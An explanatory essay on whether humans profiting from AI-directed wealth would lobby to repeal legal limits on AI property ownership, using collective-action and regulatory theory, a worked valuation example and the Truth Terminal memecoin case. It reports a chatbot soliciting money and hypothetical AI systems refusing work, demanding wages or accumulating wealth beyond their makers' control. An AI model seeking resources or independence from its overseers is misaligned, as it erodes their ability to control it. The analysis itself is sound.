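# Human Beneficiaries of AI-Controlled Wealth as a Lobby for AI Economic Rights

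## The argument that limits on AI ownership create their own opponents

In most legal systems, only a legal person, which can be a human being or a corporation, can own property, make a binding contract or bring a lawsuit. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects, alongside cars and pet dogs. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that explicitly deny AI systems personhood, and some bills in other states would also expressly ban them from owning property. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, none of these laws or bills has an expiry date, so any that are enacted will stay in force until someone acts to remove them.

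An AI system can nonetheless direct substantial wealth. An AI agent is software that plans and acts towards a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can send the money anywhere, because the network checks the key and not the legal status of whoever used it. An agent can also direct a company if a human owns the shares, signs the papers and follows the agent's instructions. The assets legally belong to the human. The best-known example of such an arrangement is Truth Terminal, a chatbot linked since 2024 with a cryptocurrency token.

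When an AI controls wealth, somebody usually makes money from it. The argument is that these people will lobby for AI economic rights, meaning the legal power of an AI system to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. If that is right, a law against AI ownership gradually creates the coalition that will repeal it, and such laws are only a temporary way to keep economic power in human hands.

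### Capacity and entitlement

A financial disability is a legal rule that stops a class of actors from owning property, making contracts or holding accounts in their own name. "Disability" has its old legal sense of incapacity, as in the disabilities of married women. People use "economic power" to mean two different things, which makes it easy to confuse what an AI system lacks under such a rule.

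Capacity is the practical power to transact and hold assets, while humans keep the final claim on the proceeds. Entitlement is a right to keep the proceeds that a court will enforce even against the humans who would otherwise take them. Suppose an AI agent turns $100,000 in a wallet into $1 million, and the human who holds the wallet moves it all to his own bank account. If the agent had only capacity, the money was already his. If he broke a promise to his investors, they could sue him, but only on their own behalf. If the agent had entitlement, a court could make him return the money to the AI.

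Putting an account in an AI system's name does not settle whether the system has real independence. A company owns its bank account and can sue a director who raids it, but its shareholders can together wind the company up and take whatever remains after it has paid its debts, a right called a residual claim. An AI system could own things on the same terms, with humans holding the residual claim. That would be very convenient for the system but would not make it independent. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, takes corporations as its model and proposes that AI systems be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (suits for damages over a wrong). The aim is to give them a stake in peaceful trade with humans, which makes sense only if they get to keep some of the gains.

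A beneficiary is any human or institution that gains from wealth an AI system controls. There are several sorts:

- A nominee holds legal title to assets that someone or something else directs, usually for a fee.
- A sponsor launches, funds or answers for an agent and takes a share of what it earns.
- A token holder owns an agent token, a tradable cryptocurrency token whose price depends on the fortunes or fame of an AI agent. He may have no contract with the agent or its sponsor at all.
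- States collect registration fees and taxes from the companies that agents direct, and vendors sell the agents computing power, software and legal paperwork.

One person can fill several of these roles. The programmer who builds an agent may control its wallet, take a share of its earnings and own many of its tokens.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Limits on AI ownership do not stop AI-directed wealth. They route it through humans.
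2. Those humans profit.
3. They would profit more without the limits.
4. They can organise better than the public that bears the costs.
5. Legislatures respond to them.

Therefore the limits bring about their own repeal.

The harm to the public in the fourth premise is partly about liability. If software can own property and be responsible for its own debts, a company can shift the blame for an accident onto an agent with no money. According to The Regulatory Review, this worry motivates the legislators behind the state laws. Humans also gradually lose influence as machines control more of the economy.

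The first two premises are hard to dispute as descriptions of what already happens, though they don't specify how much money is involved. The third is much weaker. A nominee earns a fee because the agent cannot hold title itself, so he might have nothing to sell if the law changed. Whether repeal would be a gain has to be worked out separately for each kind of beneficiary.

The conclusion also claims more than the premises support. People who would profit from looser rules have a reason to seek the easiest change that gets them the profit. That might be an exemption, a new type of company or a regulator who doesn't enforce the rules, any of which would leave the ban on AI ownership in place. The premises also don't establish how long any of this takes, and a limit that lasts eighty years has achieved most of what its drafters could have hoped for.

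### Why five sponsors can beat a hundred million voters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often will not act on it, contrary to what social scientists had long assumed. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives a short version of the reasoning. A tariff that raises the price of a crop helps every farmer who grows it, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for the tariff. One farmer's contribution will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. So a self-interested farmer keeps his money, and if every farmer reasons this way, there is no campaign.

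A hypothetical example shows how this favours small groups. Suppose repealing an ownership limit would gain the sponsors of AI agents $50 million and cost the public $100 million. If there are five equal sponsors and 100 million adults, each sponsor would gain $10 million and each adult would lose $1. Suppose also that a campaign for repeal costs $4 million and is sure to work. Any one sponsor would be willing to pay for the whole campaign, because it would still come out $6 million ahead. Few adults would spend an afternoon opposing repeal to save $1. Repeal therefore passes, even though it leaves the country $50 million worse off.

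More generally, if *n* equal members share a gain *B*, one of them will pay a campaign cost *C* alone only if *B*/*n* is greater than *C*. With these figures, that holds for up to twelve sponsors. This assumes the campaign is certain to succeed. If it has one chance in four, each of the five sponsors expects only $2.5 million, so none will act alone. Together they expect $12.5 million from a $4 million campaign, so they should split the cost. Olson thought that groups this small could usually negotiate such a deal, given time.

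If the same $50 million were split among 500,000 token holders, each would receive $100, and they would be little better placed to organise than the public. Olson called such groups "latent" because they share an interest but do not act on it. His examples were consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed, who vastly outnumber most lobbies but have no comparable organisation anywhere.

Groups can overcome this problem in two ways, and both could matter for tokens. The first is unequal stakes. If one investor holds a tenth of the tokens, repeal is worth $5 million to her, so she will pay the $4 million herself and the other holders will benefit without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The second is what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. American farm organisations, for instance, collect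 dues by deducting them from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay their members. An exchange or token issuer that takes a cut of every trade could plausibly pay for lobbying in much the same way, without asking holders for donations.

The phrase "concentrated benefits and dispersed costs" is often associated with Olson. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that his main concern was how a group gets its members to pay at all. A concentrated interest, a small group with a large stake in a policy, still has to organise. Olson also observed that established, well-off groups find selective incentives more easily than outsiders trying to enter a trade. This is a problem for the self-repeal argument, because firms that already profit from the limits may well organise sooner than firms that would profit from their removal.

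### What legislators get out of it

Even a well-organised lobby needs legislators who are willing to do what it asks. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that industries get from political parties in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, fund-raising or jobs for party workers.

Stigler argued that majorities tolerate policies that favor particular industries because elections are crude. Voters choose rarely, and they choose on everything at once. A legislator cannot hold a seat on the combined support of everyone who mildly dislikes oil import quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, because few of those people will base their vote on any one of these issues. The industries that want the subsidies, however, will work hard to replace a legislator who refuses.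 As a result, a minority's strong preferences often prevail over the weak preferences of a majority.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. He studied the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were trying to hold off a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (trucks were little threat to long-haul freight) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

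Truck weight limits were also a technical rule that few voters think about. Stigler expected politicians to carry out the strongly felt preferences of majorities. If most people come to feel strongly that machines should not own things, his theory predicts that limits on AI ownership will survive however much the sponsors spend.

The same article contains a bigger problem for the argument. Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. Oil refiners preferred an import quota that cost the public $5 billion a year to a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion. The subsidy would have been worth as much to them, but they would have had to share it with newcomers. In interstate trucking, firms filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling. Writers now call this regulatory capture, although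 Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article.

For nominees, a law against AI ownership is an entry barrier, because it means every agent with money needs a human to hold it. If nominees are few and well paid, Olson's and Stigler's arguments about small groups apply to them too, and they will lobby to keep the law.

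### Laws that change the politics around them

Neither economist was mainly interested in what happens after a law has been in force for a while. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed their research on it. Policies often create "spoils", and the people who receive them mobilise to protect and enlarge them, which strengthens the policy. For example, after Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, the veterans organised to demand further increases.

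Regulation can also unite the businesses it restricts. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the United States adopted regulations that applied across many industries, whereas earlier rules had dealt with one industry at a time. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel's finding that this made executives in unrelated businesses more aware of what they had in common. They founded or revived bodies that spoke for business as a whole, such as the Business Roundtable and the United States Chamber of Commerce. Sponsors of AI agents could do the same if one law restricted, for example, both trading agents and chatbots, whose backers otherwise have little reason to talk to each other.

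An ownership limit seems likely to set off both processes by giving spoils to the nominees and irritating the sponsors. Pierson's review gives no way to tell in advance which would be stronger. He called the research on interest groups illustrative and said nobody yet knew how common such effects were or when to expect them.

*When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) examines a neglected subject, self-undermining policies, whose effects build the opposition that later weakens or repeals them. It describes three mechanisms, one of which is that a policy imposes unexpected losses on interests that have already mobilised. This is the closest academic parallel to the self-repeal argument, but the losers in it are already organised, whereas most sponsors of AI agents would have to organise from nothing.

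Another mechanism involves strategic politicians and loss-averse voters, who mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. It probably has little effect on AI ownership, since the average voter loses nothing visible when software cannot open a bank account. The last mechanism is a wider range of alternatives, which makes a policy easier to abandon because lawmakers can see what could replace it. Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents might work like that, but it might equally well reduce the pressure for change by giving sponsors enough of what they want that they stop caring about the rest.

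Self-undermining policies are not always repealed. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups initially backed the European Union's support for biofuels, but some of them turned against it when the effects on land use and food prices became clearer. The EU reduced the support without abolishing it.

### Who has made the argument

No publication seems to contain all five premises. The version above combines the theories of Olson, Stigler, Pierson, and Jacobs and Weaver with ideas from recent writing on AI.

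The largest part of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power, as machines take over the work that made institutions depend on people. They list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the possible defences, but warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect measures of this kind to "serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps useful ones.

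Kulveit and colleagues also state that economic power becomes political power, most directly through lobbying, campaign donations and corruption. Politicians may also favour economically powerful groups simply to keep their own constituencies prosperous. Companies that build AI systems already have reason to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect such incentives to grow.

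This covers the first premise and a good part of the fifth, but it leaves out the step from evasion to repeal. If holding an agent's money through a nominee is cheap and safe, a sponsor has little reason to spend anything on changing the law. For the argument to work, evasion has to be possible, or nobody profits, but also annoying enough that people will pay to have the limit repealed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits will last for a different reason, which is that countries that accept them may fall behind countries that do not. That pressure could end a limit even without a domestic lobby.

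Other writers predict that the limits will erode for reasons other than profit. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, make a "diffusion argument" that as AI agents become embedded in social life, pressure grows to fit their actions into existing rules on responsibility and liability. Alexander and colleagues expect the law's coherence to come under strain as courts try to treat AI systems as objects while the systems behave less and less like objects. They ask what will happen when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. Those people would also be a constituency for AI ownership, but they fit the economic theory poorly because they want to give the AI money rather than make money from it.

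*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses the possibility that AI systems will try to persuade humans to let them own property and make contracts. *Personhood for digital minds is good* favours giving them market personhood like that of corporations, but warns that letting them lobby officials risks creating more coalitions seeking special favours. *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), an opinion column, warns that AI systems could quietly accumulate legal rights until they become an independent economic force. All three consider how AI systems themselves might gain rights or influence, whereas the self-repeal argument requires only that they make money for somebody.

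Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* comes closer to the third premise. It argues that property and contract rights for AGIs, AI systems able to do the work of human workers, would bring humans growth on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. Even if that is correct, on Olson's account nobody organises to get a gain spread over all of humanity. A few sponsors with $10 million each at stake would do more for repeal than a billion people who would each be somewhat richer.

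### Choosing cases to test it

Two kinds of cases test the argument better than a list of repeals would: limits that lasted even though people made money working around them, and limits that lawmakers changed over the objections of people whose income depended on them. Somebody profits from almost any repeal, so a list of repeals would seem to confirm the argument whether or not it was true.

Three current AI cases bear directly on this argument: the holders of agent tokens, the state laws against AI personhood, and Delaware's proposal. All three are too recent to show whether a limit survives for decades, so four older or larger comparisons help fill the gap. Cryptocurrency holders show whether scattered investors can become a lobby, though no law had stopped them from owning anything. New Jersey removed a limit on ownership when it let corporations own other corporations. In the Gulf states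 and China, local people have held title for foreign investors who could not hold it themselves, which is about the closest historical parallel to an AI agent's nominee.

The last comparison is with the legal limits on property for slaves and married women. Masters and husbands profited from wealth that slaves and wives earned or managed but could not legally keep, so these cases help show whether people who hold the residual claim ever want to give it up. Slaves and wives were human beings, with a claim to freedom and property that nobody has established for AI systems. They also resisted, petitioned and ran away, so the profits of masters and husbands can explain only part of why any of these limits ended.

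## Which beneficiaries would gain if AI could own property

The self-repeal argument assumes that the people who profit from AI-directed wealth would profit more without the limits. That depends on what lawmakers replace the limits with. A reform could give AI systems only the legal capacity to hold property, with humans keeping the final claim on the money, or it could also give the systems some entitlement to the money themselves. Token holders would gain from capacity but could easily lose from entitlement, while nominees would lose either way.

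### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent earns $1 million a year, and everyone expects it to do so forever. Investors discount future income at 10% a year, meaning they will pay $10 today for a permanent income of $1 a year. The agent's future earnings are therefore worth $10 million today.

Under the limits, a nominee holds the agent's assets and takes 5% of its earnings, or $50,000 a year. If the agent could hold its own assets, it would only need a custodian to look after its keys and records, for $5,000 a year. Even if the nominee became the custodian, he would lose $45,000 a year, which has a present value of $450,000, so he has good reason to defend the limits.

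Token holders get what is left after the nominee's fee, which is $950,000 a year and would be worth $9.5 million if it were safe. This assumes their tokens give them a firm claim on the agent's earnings, which many real tokens do not. But the nominee might go bankrupt or claim the money as his own, and a court might not recognise the arrangement. If this legal risk cuts the value of the tokens by 30%, they are worth $6.65 million. With capacity alone, the risk disappears and the fee falls, so the tokens are worth $9.95 million.

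If the agent may also keep a share of its earnings, the holders lose $100,000 in present value for every percentage point it keeps.

| Rule | Nominee or custodian | Token holders | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits stay | $500,000 | $6.65 million | $0 |
| Capacity alone | $50,000 | $9.95 million | $0 |
| Agent keeps 20% | $50,000 | $7.95 million | $2 million |
| Agent keeps 33% | $50,000 | $6.65 million | $3.3 million |
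| Agent keeps 50% | $50,000 | $4.95 million | $5 million |

In general, let *E* be the agent's yearly earnings, *r* the discount rate, *f* the nominee's fee and *c* the custodian's fee (both as shares of earnings), *d* the discount for legal risk and *s* the share the agent keeps. Then:

- The nominee's loss from repeal is (*f* − *c*)*E*/*r*.
- The holders' claim under the limits is worth (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)*E*/*r*.
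- The holders' claim after repeal is worth (1 − *c* − *s*)*E*/*r*, where *s* is zero if the agent has capacity alone.

Holders gain from repeal only if *s* is less than *d* + *f* − *df* − *c*. Here that is 0.30 + 0.05 − 0.015 − 0.005, or 33%.

### Which results depend on the numbers

The 33% threshold depends mostly on the 30% discount for legal risk. If legal risk cut the tokens' value by only 10%, holders would benefit from repeal only if the agent kept less than 14%, but if it cut their value by 60%, they would benefit even if the agent kept 61%. This supports the self-repeal argument, because holders would give up more to escape harsher limits. The discount rate affects all the dollar amounts but not the threshold.

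For any plausible numbers, the nominee loses whenever his fee is higher than the custodian's. Holders also prefer capacity alone to capacity plus entitlement for any plausible numbers, because every dollar the agent keeps would otherwise be theirs. They might accept some entitlement as part of a package, but they have no reason to ask for it.

The second result could fail if agents earned more when they kept some of the proceeds, as Windfall Trust argues that AGIs would. For holders to prefer entitlement on these grounds, the agent's earnings would have to rise by more than *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 25% if the agent keeps a fifth and 100% if it keeps half. This might be realistic for a future system with its own long-term goals, but a simple trading bot will not trade any better because it keeps a share.

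Holders also have to consider whether capacity would stay separate from entitlement. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) discusses a man who wants to leave an AI in charge of his intellectual property or a nonprofit he founded, and warns that the line between managing someone else's property and having one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". An agent with capacity could, for example, reinvest all its earnings and never pay anything out. Company managers sometimes do this too, but shareholders can vote them out, while thousands of scattered token holders may have no vote.

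As a rough estimate from the same figures, holders would do better to keep the limits if capacity carried more than about a one-in-three chance that the agent would immediately end up with everything.

### Nominees and the transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), Gordon Tullock tried to explain why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than normal. He argued that the gains go to whoever is in the industry when the programme starts. The price of entry then rises until newcomers earn only an ordinary return, but ending the programme would still cause them large losses.

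Suppose a state allowed only licensed nominees to hold assets for AI agents, and gave out a limited number of licences for free. If investors could earn 10% elsewhere, a licence that brought in an extra $45,000 a year would sell for $450,000. The original nominee could sell his licence and retire, and the buyer would earn only the normal 10% return. The buyer would still lose his $450,000 investment if the state repealed the limits.

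This is why, as Carden and Moore (2025) put it in *The transitional gains trap*, beneficiaries fight to keep privileges that earn them only the normal competitive return. A 2012 blog post on the same idea, *no transitional gains traps*, points out that permit holders who borrowed to buy their permits could go bankrupt, and that their banks also relied on the income. A nominee's lender might therefore lobby alongside him.

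The trap is much weaker if anyone can become a nominee. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986), Tullock described how Alaska considered paying its oil revenue to residents in cash. Any American could move there, so new arrivals would have kept reducing the payment per person. Similarly, if any adult can hold a wallet for an AI agent, newcomers will undercut the 5% fee until it barely covers the work and the legal risk. Suppose those costs come to $40,000 a year. The nominee's profit is then $10,000 a year, and repeal costs him $100,000 in present value rather than $450,000.

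How hard nominees fight AI property rights will depend partly on whether the rules make nominees scarce, as Gulf states did by allowing only citizens to act as sponsors. Nominees who already hold title also have some protection from competition, because an AI agent can't move the assets to a cheaper nominee without the current one's cooperation and can't sue him if he refuses.

### Sponsors that already own the agent

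Some sponsors built the agent, control its wallet and keep its profits. They pay no nominee, and they face little legal risk because the law already treats the agent as their property. Capacity would therefore be worth much less to them than to the token holders in the example. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that AI systems do not need a new kind of personhood to take part in commerce.

The sponsor might want protection from liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that legal personality for AI could shield engineers and developers who build autonomy into a system and "then disclaim control". If an agent earns $1 million a year but could cause a $20 million accident, a sponsor would much prefer that victims could sue only the agent. This gives the sponsor a reason, unrelated to fees, to support legal capacity for AI. A sponsor could not easily say so in a hearing, because this protection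 is exactly what worries the legislators behind the state bans.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a form of legal capacity that would give sponsors some of what they want. Its "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems would run it and humans would own it. It is meant to let courts work out which AI did what, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. Every legally valid act would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and the law would require its owners to be identifiable humans. Those owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

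This would be a decent trade for an honest sponsor. A sponsor that likes being untraceable through its agent would prefer the status quo. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates.

It is also unclear how long an A-corp would remain a case of capacity alone. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to guard the company's money and computing power because they need both for their own goals. That incentive is weak if the owners can take everything out whenever they like. Owners who leave more in the company to motivate its managers come closer to giving them a share.

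Entitlement would be far worse for the sponsor, which would lose part of something it now owns outright. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that an entity is no longer straightforwardly an object of ownership once it pursues goals independently, can alter those goals, reasons strategically about its own position and responds to norms. It argues that continuing to claim ownership of such an entity would be incompatible with modern theories of personhood and property. No sponsor would pay to promote this position, whatever its philosophical merits.

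Milder versions also leave the sponsor with a large loss. In episode *44* of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, the law professor Peter Salib suggested that an AI might owe its creator 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received a hundred times their money. A company deciding whether to build a new system might well accept those terms. But a sponsor that owns the agent in the example outright, with no nominee to pay and little legal risk, has a claim worth close to $10 million. If a law imposed Salib's terms, that claim would fall to $2 million at most.

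### Fee-collecting states and vendors

States' main interest is in registration fees. Under limits on AI ownership, an AI agent may need a human to set up a company for it to do business, and the state collects fees from that company. If AI systems could own property as people do, the agent could operate without the company and the state would lose the fees. But a new type of registered AI entity would bring in more fees. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, could profit from being the first state to offer one.

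A state can collect about the same registration fee whether the agent or a human keeps the profits. Its tax revenue need not change either, provided the law makes the agent a taxpayer. AI ownership could cause harm, but a state that registers agents operating all over the country collects all of the fees and suffers only a small part of the accidents. States are therefore likely to be friendlier to AI ownership than the public as a whole, as long as ownership requires registration.

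Of all the human beneficiaries, vendors have the clearest financial reason to want AI systems to be entitled to money of their own. A company that sells computing power, insurance or identity checks to AI agents has no claim on their profits, so it loses nothing when an agent keeps them. It may even gain, because an agent could spend its savings on more computing power, whereas token holders might spend the same money on houses. But vendors may not feel strongly about it, since a cloud provider already gets paid whether the customer is an agent or the human behind it.

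### Could the winners buy out the nominees?

In the worked example, capacity brings token holders $3.3 million and costs the nominee $450,000, so they could compensate him in full and still be $2.85 million ahead. The economist Donald Wittman raised a similar, more general objection to Tullock. *No transitional gains traps* explains his argument that if a regulation is really so wasteful, some deal must let the winners pay off the losers and leave everyone better off.

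Whether such a deal exists here depends heavily on the chosen numbers. All of the $2.85 million surplus comes from removing legal risk. The other $450,000 of the holders' gain comes from fees the nominee would lose. If the tokens carried no legal discount, the holders would gain exactly what the nominee lost and would have nothing extra to offer him. The surplus also shrinks if much of the risk is that the nominee will steal the money, because the holders' expected loss from theft is his expected gain.

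Even with a surplus, somebody would have to collect the money from thousands of token holders, each of whom would prefer that the others pay. Many nominees hold assets under private understandings, so they would have to prove what they had lost. Once people learned that each nominee would get $450,000, many would falsely claim to have been nominees.

Taxi licensing has similar problems. *nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004) argues that New York could not deregulate its cabs without wiping out the savings of drivers who owned their medallions, the city's tradable taxi permits. A gradual phase-out might not help, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin instead gave new licences to its established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. This reduced the problem but did not solve it. A state could similarly give each nominee the right to register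 a few AI owners and let him sell those places.

Nominees may not deserve compensation. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated* contends that medallion prices already reflected the chance of deregulation, like a fairly priced lottery ticket. It calculates that buyers did worse than normal if the change came within 19 years and better than normal if it came after 20. A nominee whose fee includes a premium for the risk of repeal has made much the same bet. But nominees will lobby just as hard whether or not they deserve compensation.

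Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003), a general framework for handling gains and losses from legal change, covers other options besides compensation. One is grandfathering, which lets existing arrangements continue under the old rules. Applied to AI, it might mean that new agents could own property while existing ones had to keep their nominees. The nominees would have little reason to object, at least at first, but the holders of existing tokens, who were expected to campaign for repeal, would gain nothing.

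### Could the AI pay them instead?

An agent that expected to gain from repeal might itself compensate the nominee. If the new law let the agent keep 20% of its earnings, its share would be worth $2 million, more than enough to cover the nominee's $450,000 loss. The nominees would then support repeal, removing the most obvious domestic opposition to it.

The agent cannot make a binding promise while the limits are in force. Windfall Trust notes that under current law AI systems could not sell their labour through enforceable contracts, and a deal with a nominee would be unenforceable for the same reason. After repeal, the agent would have the money but no legal duty to hand it over. It cannot pay in advance either, because everything it controls belongs to humans. A nominee who accepted $450,000 from the agent's wallet would be taking the token holders' money, and they could sue him for it.

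There are ways around this, though none is very good. A human sponsor could sign the contract if it expected to gain enough from repeal to justify the payment. The agent could put cryptocurrency into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when a condition is met. That would not require a court to recognise the agent, but someone would have to enter the change in the law into the program, and the token holders might still demand the money back. The legislature could also include the payment in the repeal law, for instance by taxing AI owners for ten years and giving the proceeds to former nominees. The nominees would then have to trust future legislatures not to cut or repeal the tax.

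Because the promise can't be enforced, the simplest private deal is therefore ruled out, but other deals might still work, especially if there are only a few nominees and one rich sponsor.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the case for AI property rights

A group that wants a law changed for profit usually needs a more respectable reason to give in public. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the standard account. Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists supplied the respectable reason, and both groups got the laws they wanted.

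Yandle explained why restrictions exist and survive. In the AI case, the natural bootleggers are the nominees, and the Baptists are people who think on principle that software should not own things, or that companies should not be able to hide behind it. Both groups want to keep the ban on AI ownership. Yandle concluded that full-scale deregulation would be rare when the two groups voted together.

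He did think that protected businesses could change their minds. AT&T had a telephone monopoly, but new technologies such as microwave and satellite transmission opened markets that its protected status barred it from entering, and those markets eventually offered more growth than the monopoly did. Nominees could change their minds for a similar reason. In the worked example, a firm that collects $50,000 from one agent would need ten clients at the custodian's price to bring in the same revenue. If AI ownership increased the number of agents with money a hundredfold, a large nominee firm might prefer to be a custodian.

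The theory can also apply when a moral argument helps people who want a restriction removed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies it to deregulation and finds that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations. It is unclear whether people who argue for AI rights on principle could help the token holders in this way.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that property rights for AI would protect humans. This argument seems well suited to lobbying because legislators could accept it without believing that AI systems are conscious or have feelings.

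He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and Alaska could not stop them by force. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder whether they might be next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. If AI systems also owned property under the same laws, they would have the same reason not to rob or kill humans, whereas an AI that owns nothing has much less to lose from a revolt.

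Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, admits that this would not restrain a single system powerful enough to take over alone. He also considers whether AI systems might coordinate well enough to rob humans without threatening each other, but doubts they would.

In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who had stopped being useful. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make today's useful systems obsolete too, so those systems will not want a rule that lets others seize their savings. This is a reasonable answer if AI progress continues, though it is less reassuring if older systems can upgrade themselves.

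Under Assadi's proposal, AI systems could refuse work and demand wages, so a company could recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to pay it back. He thinks this would give companies a stronger reason to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend. Filan asked whether a rule like this was secretly a proposal to pause AI development, since few companies would spend heavily on a system that might keep all its earnings.

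Assadi answered that companies might be confident they could train an AI to hand over its wages voluntarily, or that, as a compromise, the law could give the company a stake of less than 100% in the AI's earnings. Filan pointed out that if a company can reliably train an AI to give away its money, it can probably also train it to behave safely, and property rights would then add little. Assadi agreed that they would be pointless if such training were certain to work forever, but he expects AI systems' values to drift over generations and thinks property rights would become important then.

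If the law gave the agent all of its earnings, the token holders in the example would be better off than under the limits only if the agent voluntarily paid out more than 67% of those earnings, and buyers of the tokens would have to believe that the payments would continue indefinitely. Most investors would rather have a legal claim than depend on voluntary payments.

Assadi is an awkward ally for token holders. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists wanted the same law, but token holders want capacity, while Assadi's argument only works with entitlement, because an AI that can hold money but never keep it still has nothing to lose. He also told AXRP that property rights did not make sense for the AI systems of early 2026, since the systems that get them should have goals that stay consistent across different situations. A lobbyist could still quote him in support of a capacity bill, and some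 legislators might miss the difference, but an opponent would only have to read out the part about AI systems demanding wages.

The argument fits vendors much better. RNWY's *Should AI Have Property Rights* (2026) is a blog post by a company that builds identity systems for AI agents. It gives a sympathetic account of Assadi's essay, argues that an AI needs a persistent identity before it can own property, and ends by announcing that RNWY is building the necessary infrastructure. The post is a clear example of a company's stated principles matching its commercial interests, although it is far from a lobbying campaign. Such a vendor also has a timing problem, because most of its potential customers cannot have their own money until the law changes.

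## Truth Terminal and the people who hold AI agent tokens

GOAT, the token most closely linked to a real AI agent, gives its holders no claim on anything, unlike the token holders in the worked example, who had a firm claim on their agent's earnings. By August 2026, GOAT had lost 99% of its peak value. Its buyers are still the most obvious candidates for the constituency that the self-repeal argument predicts, because they bet money on an AI agent and wanted it to succeed.

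### How a chatbot came to have money

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, built it in 2024. According to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, he had earlier set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other without human involvement, and their more than 9,000 conversations produced a joke religion based on an old internet shock image. Ayrey trained a version of Meta's Llama model on logs of those conversations and let it start posting in June.

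The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen soon began chatting with Truth Terminal. Its replies included requests for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. On 9 July 2024 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called a no-strings grant.

The bot had also suggested launching its own token and selling it only to people who had engaged with it enough. On 10 October, before the bot had launched a token, an anonymous user launched GOAT (Goatseus Maximus) on Pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins, which are tokens whose price depends on a joke or internet attention. The bot's account endorsed GOAT, and within about a week all GOAT tokens together were worth $225 million, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

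Traders then got the chatbot to provide a wallet address and sent nearly two million GOAT to it, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* valued the wallet at more than $500,000 in the week after the endorsement. Its value appeared to pass $1 million on 18 October, when a second token the bot had inspired, Fartcoin, jumped in price, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024).

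All such figures depend on the date, because the tokens' prices are volatile. The gift of nearly two million GOAT tokens would have been worth about $2.6 million at the peak price of $1.35 in November 2024, but less than $30,000 at the August 2026 price on CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page. Neither figure is the wallet's total value, because the wallet has also held other memecoins and acquired more GOAT in January 2025.

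The extent of the AI's control is also debatable. The model only writes the posts, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* notes that Ayrey approves them, although The Information reported that the bot promoted GOAT unprompted. Ayrey told Zarinah Agnew much the same about his role, saying that the model produces many possible continuations and he selects among them. According to Protos, he could also alter the code or shut the bot down at any moment. The first "AI millionaire" wrote drafts that persuaded people to send money, but a human managed the wallet that received it.

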